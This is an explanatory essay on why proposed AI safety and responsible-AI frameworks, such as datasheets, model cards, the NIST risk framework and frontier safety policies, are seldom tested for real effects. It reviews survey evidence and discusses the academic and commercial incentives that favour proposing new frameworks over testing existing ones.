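# Why proposed AI safety frameworks rarely receive empirical validation

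## What AI safety frameworks are and what validating one means

An AI safety framework is a set of principles, steps or rules for organisations to follow to make their AI systems safer. Governments, standards bodies, companies and academic groups have published hundreds of them. Some are checklists for a team building a loan-scoring model, and others are policies that the largest AI developers use to decide whether a new model is fit for release. Validating a framework means testing empirically whether it does what its makers claim. Those claims range from ease of use to fewer people being harmed, and evidence for the modest claims is often treated as evidence for the ambitious ones.

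### Kinds of framework

The most general frameworks are statements of ethical principles. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, for example, call for human oversight, transparency and accountability. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites these guidelines as an example of guidance too general to put into practice.

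Risk-management processes are closer to daily work. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023 and is now revising, groups an organisation's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how a company manages its AI work as a whole, and outside bodies can certify that a company meets them.

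Documentation templates are narrower. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. It would explain why the dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses it suits. A model card records a trained model's performance, intended use and limitations.

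In an audit, someone other than the builders examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. The framework covers testing, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon because it failed a series of tasks that such work requires. The developer would then have to show that the tasks were hard enough and that the model performed as well as it could.

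Frontier safety frameworks are policies that developers publish for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, calls for stronger safeguards when models reach capability thresholds.

Kuehnert and colleagues use "framework" only for high-level guidance and call practical instruments "tools". A broader sense that covers both works better for discussing validation, because a checklist and a corporate policy each depend on the claim that people who follow it will build safer systems than they otherwise would.

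### From publication to reduced harm

The claim that a safety framework reduces harm depends on a chain of events. Someone publishes the framework, an organisation adopts it, and its staff comply. Compliance changes what they build, measure, delay or refuse to release, and that change reduces harm. The later steps differ between kinds of framework.

| Kind of framework | Staff comply when | Practice changes when | Harm falls if |
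|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | a team checks its plans against each principle | the team redesigns or drops a product | the original product would have hurt people |
| Risk-management process | managers record risks and name an owner for each | someone with authority alters or stops a system because of a recorded risk | the alteration removes a real source of harm |
| Documentation template | authors fill in the fields accurately | a reader picks a different dataset or model | the rejected choice would have done damage |
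| Audit | the company grants access and the auditor applies the criteria | the company repairs what the auditor found | the faults were ones that hurt people |
| Safety case | the developer writes the argument and a reviewer examines it | the reviewer rejects a weak case and the developer adds safeguards | the safeguards hold up outside the laboratory |
| Frontier safety framework | the developer runs the promised tests on time | a high score delays a release or brings in stronger protection | the threshold and the protection match the danger |

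Success at one link does not establish success at the next, though writers on frameworks often reason as if it did. Gebru and colleagues, for instance, report that researchers had released datasets with datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun internal pilots. They conclude that datasheets "have therefore already begun to increase transparency and accountability". The pilots are evidence of adoption, but the conclusion also requires evidence for the links after adoption.

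Model cards and datasheets have been widely adopted but poorly followed. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the papers introducing them have more than 2,000 citations each, and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face has adopted model cards. The same paper cites studies that found such documents inconsistent and incomplete.

An organisation can also comply with a framework without changing anything. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, had a large language model play four roles in a lending company, from senior executive to the owner of a single system, and apply the NIST framework to difficult cases. In all 120 answers, the model turned the framework into sensible activity for the assigned role. Only 57 answers earned full credit for governance value, meaning that the activity improved the organisation's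 ability to see, decide or correct something. Only 22, all among those 57, showed a plausible way of reducing risk. The enterprise executive, the most senior role, earned full credit for governance value in all 30 answers, compared with 18 of 30 for the executive one level down and 3 of 30 for the system owner, who could see problems but lacked the authority to act on them.

A language model wrote these answers and a language model scored them, under rules that made the grade for risk reduction harder to earn. The scores don't measure rates in real companies. The useful part is the scoring scheme, which checks for activity, governance and risk reduction separately.

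A framework can change companies' practice without reducing harm. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to rules strategically, so compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere or becomes hidden. The paper presents no measurements, but counting compliant firms could not rule out such an outcome.

NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves evaluation of the framework, including any measure of "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness, to future work. It lists nine benefits that users can expect, including clearer processes, better awareness of trade-offs and a stronger organisational culture, but reduced harm is not one of them.

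### Usability, efficacy, effectiveness

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, define three terms that help sort this evidence. *Usability* is how easily a particular group can use a tool. *Efficacy* is the extent to which the tool produces a desired outcome in ideal experimental settings. *Effectiveness* is the extent to which an evaluator can establish that using the tool causes the desired outcome in a given context. Most of the evaluations they reviewed were about usability.

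Suppose an analyst in a laboratory follows a tutorial for a software toolkit that detects unfair predictions. This is a reasonable test of usability, since the analyst would use much the same computer and similar data at work. It is a poor test of effectiveness because it leaves out most of what determines whether the unfairness gets fixed, including colleagues, deadlines and managers. At work, the analyst may find the unfairness easily but fail to persuade anyone to fix it.

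Making a framework more usable can make it less effective. Gebru and colleagues did not want anyone to automate datasheets, because answering the questions is supposed to make dataset creators reflect on what they are doing. An automatic version would probably do better in a usability test, but it would remove the work meant to prompt that reflection.

*Internal validity* is how well a study's design supports its causal claim. It is weaker when something other than the framework could explain the result, when participants drop out, or when the comparison group also gets access to the framework. *External validity* is how well the findings carry over to other people and places. For example, a trial on volunteers who already care about AI ethics may have high internal validity but overstate how much the framework would help an indifferent team. Tighter control usually makes the setting more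 artificial, so evaluators often have to give up some of one kind of validity to get more of the other.

The word "validated" can cover different kinds of evidence. When Kuehnert and colleagues checked which tools had any validation, they counted hypothetical case studies as well as experiments, pilots and results from real use. That is a fair way to survey a young field, but a hypothetical case study cannot show that a tool had any effect.

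### Testing the system and testing the framework

Most of what people call AI safety testing evaluates AI systems rather than safety frameworks. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a service that grades models' performance in selected areas. A buyer can use such a grade to learn how well a model performs, but not whether its developer followed NIST's risk framework or whether following it helped.

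A well-known audit that Gebru and colleagues cite as part of their motivation has the same limitation. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33 per cent on darker-skinned women. The audit exposed a fault in the products, but because it examined only finished products, it could not show whether better documentation would have prevented the fault.

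Testing a model is easy to confuse with validating a frontier safety framework, because the framework includes tests of the model. A developer might run a dangerous-capability test, find that the model scores below the threshold, and release it. That score is evidence about the model, and it would have been the same if the developer had never published a framework. Evidence about the framework would have to come from other checks, such as whether the prescribed tests catch a model that evaluators already know to be dangerous, or whether a score over the threshold actually delays a launch.

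Tests of AI systems can help validate a framework by providing outcome measures. If teams that used a fairness checklist built models with smaller differences in error rates between groups than comparable teams without one, that would be evidence that the checklist helped. The comparison is needed to estimate what the teams that used the checklist would have done without it.

### A worked example: datasheets and data misuse

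Berman and colleagues use a dataset documentation template as an example, and one goal they consider for it is reducing the misuse of data. They write out the template's *theory of change*, the series of causal statements that connects a tool to its goal. In this theory, if creators record the relevant characteristics of their datasets, and practitioners review that record before choosing a dataset, then practitioners will train models only on data that suits the task. Datasheets are a real template of this kind, and there is enough research on datasets to identify what each step would require.

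A template has to be usable to be published. Gebru and colleagues spent about a year on their datasheet template and improved it through usability testing. They wrote trial datasheets for two well-known datasets and watched product teams at two large technology companies use the questions. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections.

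Datasheet adoption is the share of datasets released in a given period that come with a datasheet. Lists of prominent adopters don't provide this share because they omit the total number of datasets released. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) describes the uptake of data documentation standards as uneven.

To check compliance, someone has to read the documents. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) did this in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* for 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories, marking each item of information as present or absent. They drew most of the items from the datasheet questions. Of the 100 datasets, 95 came with a description of tasks people had already used them for, 62 with recommended uses, and two with uses to avoid, the item most directly relevant to misuse. None came with an analysis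 of the potential impact on the people in the data.

Those figures reflect badly on general practice but are less informative about datasheets. The researchers chose datasets for their popularity, whether or not the creators had adopted the template, and 70 of the 100 had not been updated since the start of 2021. A proper test of compliance would include only datasets whose creators had adopted the template, and it would check their answers against the data, since a completed field can still be wrong.

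To show that the datasheet changes practice, an observer would need to see people open it before they choose a dataset, and then choose differently because of it. Server logs could show that people opened it, but showing that it changed their choice requires a comparison. Berman and colleagues sketch two. An evaluator could randomly assign participants in a laboratory to work with or without the template, which supports a causal claim in an artificial setting. Or an evaluator could follow several teams at several sites over a long period, which is more realistic but leaves room for other explanations. For instance, a team may read and believe a warning but use the dataset anyway because it has no alternative.

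The final link is misuse itself, which researchers have shown can be detected. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three ethically troubled datasets of faces and people. According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), this work also showed that papers had used retracted datasets hundreds of times in the months after retraction. Such counts can depend on how researchers search. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four software projects still using MS-Celeb-1M, a withdrawn collection of face images, where earlier researchers had found 21. But the later team searched with Google after GitHub's own search found no projects, so the search method may explain some of the drop.

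Testing the link requires comparing datasets that have datasheets with similar ones that don't, and none of these studies did that. The evaluator would also have to define misuse beforehand. Gebru and colleagues aim to prevent *unintentional* misuse, and a datasheet can hardly stop someone who knowingly ignores a restriction. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) points out that creators cannot enforce their terms once third parties hold the data, and *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) adds that derived datasets can lose the original's documentation. Counting deliberate and accidental misuse together could make a useful template look ineffective. Misuse is also only a proxy for harm, since a student paper that stretches a dataset beyond its purpose may hurt nobody, while a commercial product that does so could hurt thousands.

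An effect can shrink quickly along the way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of all creators adopt the template, 60 per cent of those state the unsuitable uses, half of the people about to misuse the data by accident read the warning, and one in five of those readers then picks a different dataset. If misuse is spread evenly across datasets, the template prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3 per cent, of accidental misuse. An adoption rate of 50 per cent would look like a success, but the effect on misuse would be very hard to detect.

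### When the stated aim is transparency

A defender of datasheets could object that nobody promised they would reduce misuse. Gebru and colleagues give the main objectives of datasheets as careful reflection by dataset creators and informed decisions by dataset users, and they state that datasheets are not a complete solution to bias or harm. On that reading, a test should measure whether datasheets lead to that reflection and those decisions, and finding no drop in misuse would not show that they had failed.

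The objection is correct but incomplete. Berman and colleagues likewise treat transparency, less misuse and accountability as separate aims of a documentation template, each needing its own test. But counting completed fields does not test transparency, because a document can disclose a fact without anyone learning it. In a fair test, researchers might give one group the datasheet and another the ordinary download page, then ask both groups what the data contains and which tasks it is unfit for.

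Whether a document is exempt from harm tests also depends on the claim made for it, so the exemption ends when someone uses the same document for a more ambitious purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet, partly so that the next user need not reconstruct earlier decisions about the data. An evaluator could check that benefit by timing the next user. A regulator who imposed the same rule to prevent discriminatory lending would be claiming that it reduces harm, and would need evidence about lending. The regulator should also check whether the rule increases harm. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that unvalidated tools can create a false sense of assurance, and a reviewer who has a complete datasheet may examine the data itself less closely.

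## How many frameworks have been tested

About a third of responsible-AI tools have published evidence that their makers checked them in some way, counting hypothetical case studies as checks. Tests of whether a tool changes what developers build are much rarer, and the main reviews of the field don't report how many frameworks reduce harm. The reviews cover different sets of frameworks and define a test differently, so pooling their figures would be a mistake.

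### The supply of frameworks

*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou et al., 2026) reports more than 80 AI ethics frameworks since 2016. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, a review of the field up to the end of 2020 found 169 AI ethics documents. Only 39 contained concrete tools, and organisations used almost all of those tools internally, without outside oversight.

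Practical tools have since multiplied. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and Papademas and colleagues counted 938 entries in it on 17 July 2025. It includes software libraries, training courses, checklists and risk-management guides, as well as 24 trust marks, which label an AI system as trustworthy if it meets set criteria. The researchers recorded the benefits each trust mark scheme claims, such as lower risk, but did not investigate whether the schemes deliver them.

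A single framework can contain dozens of separate measures. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They picked documents that were already widely discussed, so the total is not an estimate of how many mitigations exist. A NIST guide to generative AI and a British government paper on frontier AI together supplied 373 of the 831.

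Saeri and colleagues included only items that fit their definition of a mitigation, which is an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. But they say they did not evaluate whether the mitigations are effective. An entry in their database therefore shows only that someone proposed the measure as a way to reduce risk. Four of the 13 documents did not link their measures to particular risks, so an evaluator has no stated outcome to test.

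### Tools with any validation

Kuehnert and colleagues are the most useful source on what share of tools have any validation. They searched the academic indexes Google Scholar and Scopus for phrases such as "responsible AI auditing" and kept the top 100 results for each. Removing duplicates left 1,313 papers, and they added the tools listed in five earlier reviews. Many of the papers were about other subjects, such as using AI to audit company accounts.

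The final set contained 226 tools. Each had to offer a concrete method and specify its intended users or the stage of development it addressed. The researchers left out statements of principle, very narrow techniques, and anything designed for a single organisation or for governments.

They then checked whether each tool's creators had validated it in any way before publishing it. Of the 226 tools, 82 met this standard, or 36.3 per cent. The paper gives the number of unvalidated tools as 151, or 63.7 per cent, but the 151 is probably a slip, since 63.7 per cent of 226 is 144. Even if 151 were correct, the total would be 233 and the validated share would still be about 35 per cent.

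The broad definition of validation is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because it included tests of a tool's code and hypothetical case studies. Datasheets for datasets are among the 82 because of real-world pilots, but those pilots are evidence only of adoption.

The count could also be too low, because it includes only validation done before publication. If an independent group tested a tool three years later, the tool could still be counted as unvalidated.

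There is also some doubt about the labelling. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same small subset of tools to check their agreement, then divided up the rest. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, they scored 0.88 for the stage of development and 0.82 for the intended user. They report no score for whether a tool had been validated, although the 36 per cent figure depends on that judgement.

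Most of the validated tools are for technical staff. Of these tools, 78.0 per cent are intended at least partly for developers, 18.3 per cent for organisational leaders and 9.8 per cent for affected communities. This partly reflects how few tools exist for leaders and communities, validated or not. Still, someone looking for a validated tool to help executives decide whether to build or withdraw a product has only about 15 to choose from.

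### Tests of effectiveness

Berman and colleagues examined a smaller group of tools more closely. Between October and December 2022, they collected 243 tools from earlier reviews and a keyword search of a large computing library. They discarded 98, including 35 mathematical methods that practitioners could not use directly and 17 high-level frameworks. From the remaining 145, they selected 27 tools and analysed 37 publications about them.

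Only four of the 37 publications directly discuss effectiveness, and they differ a good deal:

- One reports a case study of a workshop guide in a classroom.
- One studies another workshop guide over a series of pilot workshops.
- One asserts that its guide has a social impact because it helps people explore ethical questions.
- One observes that feedback from users captures only part of what makes a project succeed.

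Only the first two were designed to study effectiveness, and both describe what they measured as "initial effectiveness". They took place in a classroom and a series of workshops, which differ from a product team's ordinary work.

Four of the 37 publications (11 per cent) discuss effectiveness, but this is not a reliable estimate for all responsible-AI publications, because Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety. They wanted different kinds of tool, from different sectors, for different stages of development and with different evidence of adoption. That helps to discover what sorts of evaluation exist, but it gives an unusual kind of tool about as much weight as a common one, so the sample is a poor guide to how common each sort of evaluation is.

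Most of the evaluations were small and qualitative. Nine publications used workshops, seven used surveys to follow up another activity, and seven relied on worked examples, in which the makers demonstrate the tool on a sample problem. Evaluators often gave participants the same few public datasets, such as US census records from 1994. Some recruited only from the technology company where they worked, and others recruited computer science students.

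Such studies can still expose serious faults. In one, almost half of the participants could not correctly interpret a model's behavior with the tool alone. A tool with that problem is unlikely to be effective, so a usability test can be a cheap way to rule it out.

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed papers, mainly to learn how companies' practices have changed. They started from studies of practitioners rather than a list of tools. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and some papers combined methods. Only two papers reported controlled experiments.

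Deng and colleagues found two papers from 2019 and 49 from 2024, so the field is no longer small. Researchers have evidently gained access to people in industry, but they have mostly used it to ask about practice and have seldom tested an intervention.

The count of two covers only the experiments on responsible-AI tools that met the inclusion rules. A paper had to be peer-reviewed, use empirical methods with human participants, include people who work in industry, and concern AI specifically. These rules would exclude a benchmark of bias-removal software with no human participants, an experiment in which students tried a fairness checklist, a study confined to public-sector developers, and an internal company report.

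The 161 papers are also the wrong denominator for a success rate, because many of them aim to describe how people work and have no framework to test. The two experiments are therefore evidence about researchers' methods, but we can't use them to calculate what share of frameworks has passed or failed a trial.

### Frameworks in health care

Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, searched eight academic databases and the websites of international organisations. They identified 19 governance frameworks from 10,175 database records and some additional documents. Only six came from primary studies, meaning original research, even though health care researchers routinely test treatments before recommending them. That classification describes how people developed a framework, not whether it worked afterwards.

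The reviewers also scored each framework from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including implementability, which covers feasibility, barriers, resources and whether an organisation could sustain the framework. Seventeen of the 19 scored 3 or less for implementability. The framework with the highest overall rating, a 2024 document from the World Health Organization, scored 2. A low score means the document gives little guidance on putting the framework into practice, but a hospital might still use it well. Eighteen of the 19 frameworks include validating or evaluating AI systems among their processes, yet few provide comparable evidence about themselves.

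Alami and colleagues finish by proposing a further governance model of their own, which they leave to future research to test.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), which describes the oversight of an AI assistant inside an electronic health record system, similarly notes that Hussein and colleagues' review of 35 governance frameworks lacks data from governance programmes in operation. The paper presents its own programme as evidence that continuous oversight is feasible, which is a more modest claim than that it makes patients safer.

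Some statistics in this literature can be mistaken for validation rates. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for judging medical AI and found few validated tools. It also reports that only 11.4 per cent achieved methodological rigour. To meet that standard, a framework had to require developers to test their models on independent data and to consider the design of the study that produced the data. The 11.4 per cent is therefore the share of frameworks that require strong evidence about AI models, whether or not anyone has tested the frameworks themselves.

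### Faults in the contents

Comparing a framework's contents with existing research can sometimes reveal a fault without a trial. In *Risky Analysis*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed 18 AI governance tools, mostly from governments and intergovernmental bodies. More than 38 per cent, which would be seven of the 18, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that published research had shown to be problematic. The measures concerned fairness and explainability, and part of the problem was that people applied them in unsuitable settings. At least 12 items in the OECD catalogue had the same fault.

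The sample was small, and the researchers chose it to cover different regions and institutions, so the percentage is weak evidence about governance tools in general. It also counts a guide that mentions a doubtful measure in passing the same as software that calculates a score with it, though the software is more worrying. The review did not establish that any of these tools had caused harm.

The finding is still useful because adoption and usability studies could easily miss this kind of fault. A faulty measure may be simple to calculate and popular with busy teams, in which case better compliance would spread the mistake. Kaye and Dixon did not set out to count the tools that had undergone quality assessment, but they noticed that some providers had carried one out and others had not.

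### The size of the gap

Under the loosest definition of validation, 64 per cent of the tools in Kuehnert and colleagues' review had none. That figure is a reasonable estimate for practical tools in the academic literature, but it may not hold for the full OECD catalogue, which includes many kinds of entry that the review did not sample.

A strict definition of validation would require a comparison showing that the framework changed developers' practice in real conditions. No review has applied that definition to a representative sample, so there is no reliable estimate of how many frameworks meet it. Berman and colleagues found two studies of initial effectiveness among 37 publications, and Deng and colleagues found two experiments among 161 papers, which suggests that at most a few per cent of tools would qualify. The share would presumably be smaller if the comparison also had to show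 less harm.

Frontier safety frameworks are largely missing from these counts. Berman and colleagues finished their search in 2022, before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Kuehnert and colleagues excluded tools made for a single organisation. There is little reason to think the evidence for them is stronger, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a lack of evidence on how well mitigations work in the real world.

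Unpublished evaluations by companies could raise the share of tools counted as validated, especially under the loose definition. Industry produced 15 of the 27 tools that Berman and colleagues studied, and a company can see how its own staff use a tool when outsiders cannot. If the makers of a quarter of the 144 unvalidated tools had run a usability test and never released it, counting those 36 tools would raise the validated share from 36 to 52 per cent.

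The strict figure would be harder to change, because a company would need to have compared teams that used the framework with similar teams that did not, and tracked what each team built. Some large companies may have done this, but the published work does not suggest that it is common. Companies also have more reason to publicise successes than failures, so their unpublished results could well be less favourable than the public ones.

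Berman and colleagues excluded internal evaluations on the grounds that only public documents can inform other people's decisions about which tools to use. An unpublished trial doesn't help a hospital or regulator choose between two frameworks.

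## Why frameworks are proposed more often than they are tested

Writing a new AI safety framework is usually quicker, cheaper and better rewarded than testing an old one. A researcher can propose a framework alone, but testing one in real conditions requires a company's cooperation and a longer study, and may produce a null result (no detectable effect) that journals don't want. Few buyers or regulators ask for such tests. There is reasonable evidence that cost and the lack of outside demand discourage testing, but little evidence that journals' aversion to null results does. Career pressure alone can't explain the shortage, since medical researchers face similar pressure and still run trials.

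### What journals and conferences reward

Researchers in neighbouring fields report that their institutions favour new ideas over checks on existing ones. In software engineering, *From Papers to Progress* (2026) describes journals, hiring committees and funders that reward novelty, while replications and negative results must meet a higher standard to be accepted. One participant complained that "too much effort goes into chasing 'new' rather than consolidating our knowledge". Testing someone else's framework is much like replication, because the idea is already published and the tester gets little credit.

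Researchers seem to value this work. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) surveyed people who study how computing is taught and found that they valued replication. The concern was whether research culture and incentives made it feasible and professionally sustainable. Respondents suggested awards, funding and special conference tracks.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises two older theories that explain how this can happen without anyone behaving badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people who are rewarded for easily measured tasks may neglect others. Scientists rewarded for the number of papers they publish may therefore neglect careful verification, which is harder to measure. Smaldino and McElreath used a model in 2016 to show that weaker research methods can spread when careers depend on publication, even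 if nobody cheats. For example, a laboratory that publishes three untested frameworks may place more students in academic jobs than one that spends the same time testing a single framework, and those students take its habits with them.

Research on responsible AI offers more direct evidence, though it concerns literature reviews. In *The Role of Protocol Papers, Scoping Reviews, and Systematic Reviews*, Hillis, Bagheri and Marshall (2025) looked for protocols, which are research plans that scientists publish before a study begins. Health researchers consider protocols essential for clinical trials, but AI journals appear less willing to publish them. Of the 100 results the search returned from IEEE Xplore, a large engineering library, only 16 were protocols for systematic reviews. The paper also cites a study of 3,066 systematic reviews in engineering, 99 per cent of which had no registered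 protocol.

Journals may not be to blame for those figures. Many software engineering researchers cite a well-known guideline that recommends publishing a separate protocol in advance, then put the protocol in the final paper anyway. They may be following custom, or may not know why publishing it first matters.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, have begun to include reproducibility in their guidelines. The guidelines should make experiments on models easier to repeat, but they don't require someone who proposes a governance framework to show that any company changed its practice.

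A bigger weakness of the publication argument is that many frameworks come from governments, standards bodies and companies, which don't need journals because they can publish on their own websites. Academic rewards may explain why professors propose so many frameworks, but they can't explain why NIST left evaluating its own framework to future work.

### The usability trap

Some venues require evidence, but the kind they require can leave a paper's main claim untested. Berman and colleagues discuss the *usability trap*, a problem Olsen named in an analysis of research on user interface systems. Researchers believe they must run a usability experiment, even a flawed one, to get a paper accepted, but the assumptions and practical limits of these experiments make them poorly suited to complex systems.

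Suppose a team writes a workshop guide meant to stop companies from releasing discriminatory hiring software. Reviewers expect a user study, so the team spends an afternoon taking twelve engineers through the guide and asks how clear they found it. Eleven like it. That is enough to publish the paper, but nobody knows whether the guide would keep any discriminatory software off the market, which might have taken a year to find out.

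The habit extends beyond responsible AI. Berman and colleagues cite a review by Ledo and colleagues of toolkits for building interactive software, which found four kinds of evaluation:

- demonstrations of what people could make with a toolkit
- studies of people using it
- measurements of its technical performance
- informal checks against design guidelines

None of these shows whether a team that adopts the toolkit goes on to build better products.

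The trap is a plausible cause of the large number of usability studies, but nobody has shown that it is the main one. Berman and colleagues worked from published documents and did not ask tool makers why they chose their methods. Makers may also start with usability because it is an easy first check. Still, several of the publications they reviewed list effectiveness in practice as future work, so at least some makers knew they had not tested it.

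Olsen recommends choosing an evaluation that fits the claim. Greenberg and Buxton, two other critics of usability testing, make a similar argument and point out that a tool can be usable but useless. The workshop team could follow this advice by tracking which products companies release, or by claiming only that engineers find the guide clear.

### The cost of a field test

Work inside real organisations is slow and produces few papers. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) compares two doctoral students, one who avoids field work and publishes perhaps three papers a year, and another who may spend months on engineering to get a system deployed, "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper". Testing a framework is different from deploying an AI system, but it also requires a partner organisation and a lot of work that doesn't count as research.

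A field test also needs the partner company's permission at every stage. To compare ten teams that use a safety checklist with ten that don't, a researcher needs the company to assign the teams, keep the assignment unchanged for months and disclose the faults in what the teams built. Berman and colleagues say the difficulty of getting access to AI practitioners is well documented, and they doubt that individual researchers have the expertise, capacity or incentives for long studies at several sites. Researchers may also have to pay participants. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research that found end-users need financial incentives to take part in audits.

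Companies cannot easily cite lack of access as a reason for not testing their own tools. Many tools come from industry, and large software companies routinely run randomised experiments on their products. Such a company could give a checklist to half of its teams and compare the results, but it may see little commercial benefit in doing so. Berman and colleagues argue that companies invest in responsible AI partly for profit, and that better evaluations may therefore need support from research centres or government agencies.

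High costs are a good explanation for the lack of field trials, but habit and reviewers' expectations probably matter more for the lack of simple laboratory experiments. Researchers already recruit students and engineers for usability workshops. Asking a random half of them to do the same task without the tool would add little expense and provide a comparison. Yet Deng and colleagues' review showed that researchers rarely run such experiments.

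### When builders evaluate their own work

Developers of responsible-AI tools often evaluate the tools themselves. In three of the 37 publications that Berman and colleagues reviewed, the developers reported on their experience using their own tool. A developer who runs a proper trial risks discovering that years of work had no effect, and then has to decide whether to publish the result.

The risk of a null result may matter less to a framework's builder than the time a trial takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a positive result is worth six months of work to the builder, a null result sets the builder back three months, and the trial takes nine months. A builder who is 80 per cent sure the framework works can expect a benefit of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 3, or 4.2 months. Even if a null result did no damage, the expected benefit would be only 4.8 months, well short of the nine months spent,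 so the builder does better to write another framework. A buyer would value the trial more, because a null result would save the buyer from paying for something useless.

There is little evidence that builders avoid or hide null results. *From Papers to Progress* reports the higher bar for negative results in software engineering, but the reviews of responsible-AI tools could not count unpublished trials. Some criticism is published. For example, one evaluation that Berman and colleagues reviewed found several gaps between what fairness toolkits could do and what practitioners needed. Builders can also gain from testing, since proof that a tool works would be a strong argument for adopting it.

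Some builders may think a test is unnecessary. Kuehnert and colleagues noticed that experts had built some of the unvalidated tools, that some builders had consulted relevant groups, and that some tools let users send feedback. They suggest that these builders "may not feel the need" to validate a tool after such careful development. They inferred this motive without surveying the builders, and they don't say how many unvalidated tools had these features.

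Careful development is a poor substitute for a test. Consultation can make a tool clearer and more relevant, and feedback can reveal what annoys its users, but neither shows what those users would have done without the tool. The people an AI product harms may also never get to give feedback, because they don't use the tool.

Model cards show how a well-regarded tool can have a weakness that its creators' own examples don't reveal. The creators illustrated the cards with two hypothetical case studies, but Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research which found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms. Information about those harms might be more useful to affected communities, whom the creators explicitly wanted to serve.

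### Little demand for proof

Builders would have more reason to test their frameworks if buyers and regulators refused to use untested ones. In education, for example, government agencies wanted evidence before they invested in new curricula and learning technology. The US Department of Education's research institute therefore created the What Works Clearinghouse, which assesses evaluations of teaching methods and publishes their findings. The World Bank also has programmes that fund evaluations of development projects.

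Responsible AI has developed under little such pressure. Berman and colleagues describe a history of minimal public oversight and hardly any formal accreditation for AI practitioners. Certification doesn't supply that pressure either, because a company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without showing that following the standard prevented any harm.

Buyers probably don't ask for evidence either. Kuehnert and colleagues hypothesise that busy organisations are unlikely to look for evidence about a tool if its documentation mentions none, but nobody has tested this by studying how organisations choose tools. Many people in industry do want advice, and a publisher can meet that demand with an untested checklist. In a survey that Kuehnert and colleagues cite, 78 per cent of technology workers wanted more guidance on ethical issues.

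The best defence of regulators is that they can't reasonably demand proof that nobody knows how to produce. Responsible AI has no agreed measures of success or definition of a control group. If a regulator banned untested frameworks, companies might have none left, and a plausible untested framework may well be better than nothing.

That is a good reason to tolerate untested frameworks for a while, but it is also a reason to fund tests. Education agencies faced a similar problem, since schools differ greatly and test scores measure learning imperfectly. They responded by developing common standards for judging evaluations.

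### A critic's untested framework

In *The Moral Check* (September 2026), Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali reviewed what they describe as 130 empirical studies of AI governance and called the field "procedurally mature but scientifically immature". They found little proof that frameworks reduce harm and little prospective validation, in which researchers choose the outcome measure and the comparison before they know the results. They had excluded 118 papers from the review as "conceptual blueprints lacking empirical validation". They also proposed their own framework, SAGE-X, but reported no test of it.

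SAGE-X is supposed to decide whether a company may release an AI model. Assessors give the model three scores out of 100, for foresight about risks (F), justification of its design (J) and continuous auditing (A). They also check whether it has crossed any absolute safety limit. The final score is

G × (0.35F + 0.35J + 0.30A),

where G is 0 if the model has crossed a limit and 1 otherwise. The company may release the model only if G is 1 and the final score is at least 80. Multiplying by G is a sensible precaution, because it prevents excellent paperwork from making up for a dangerous fault.

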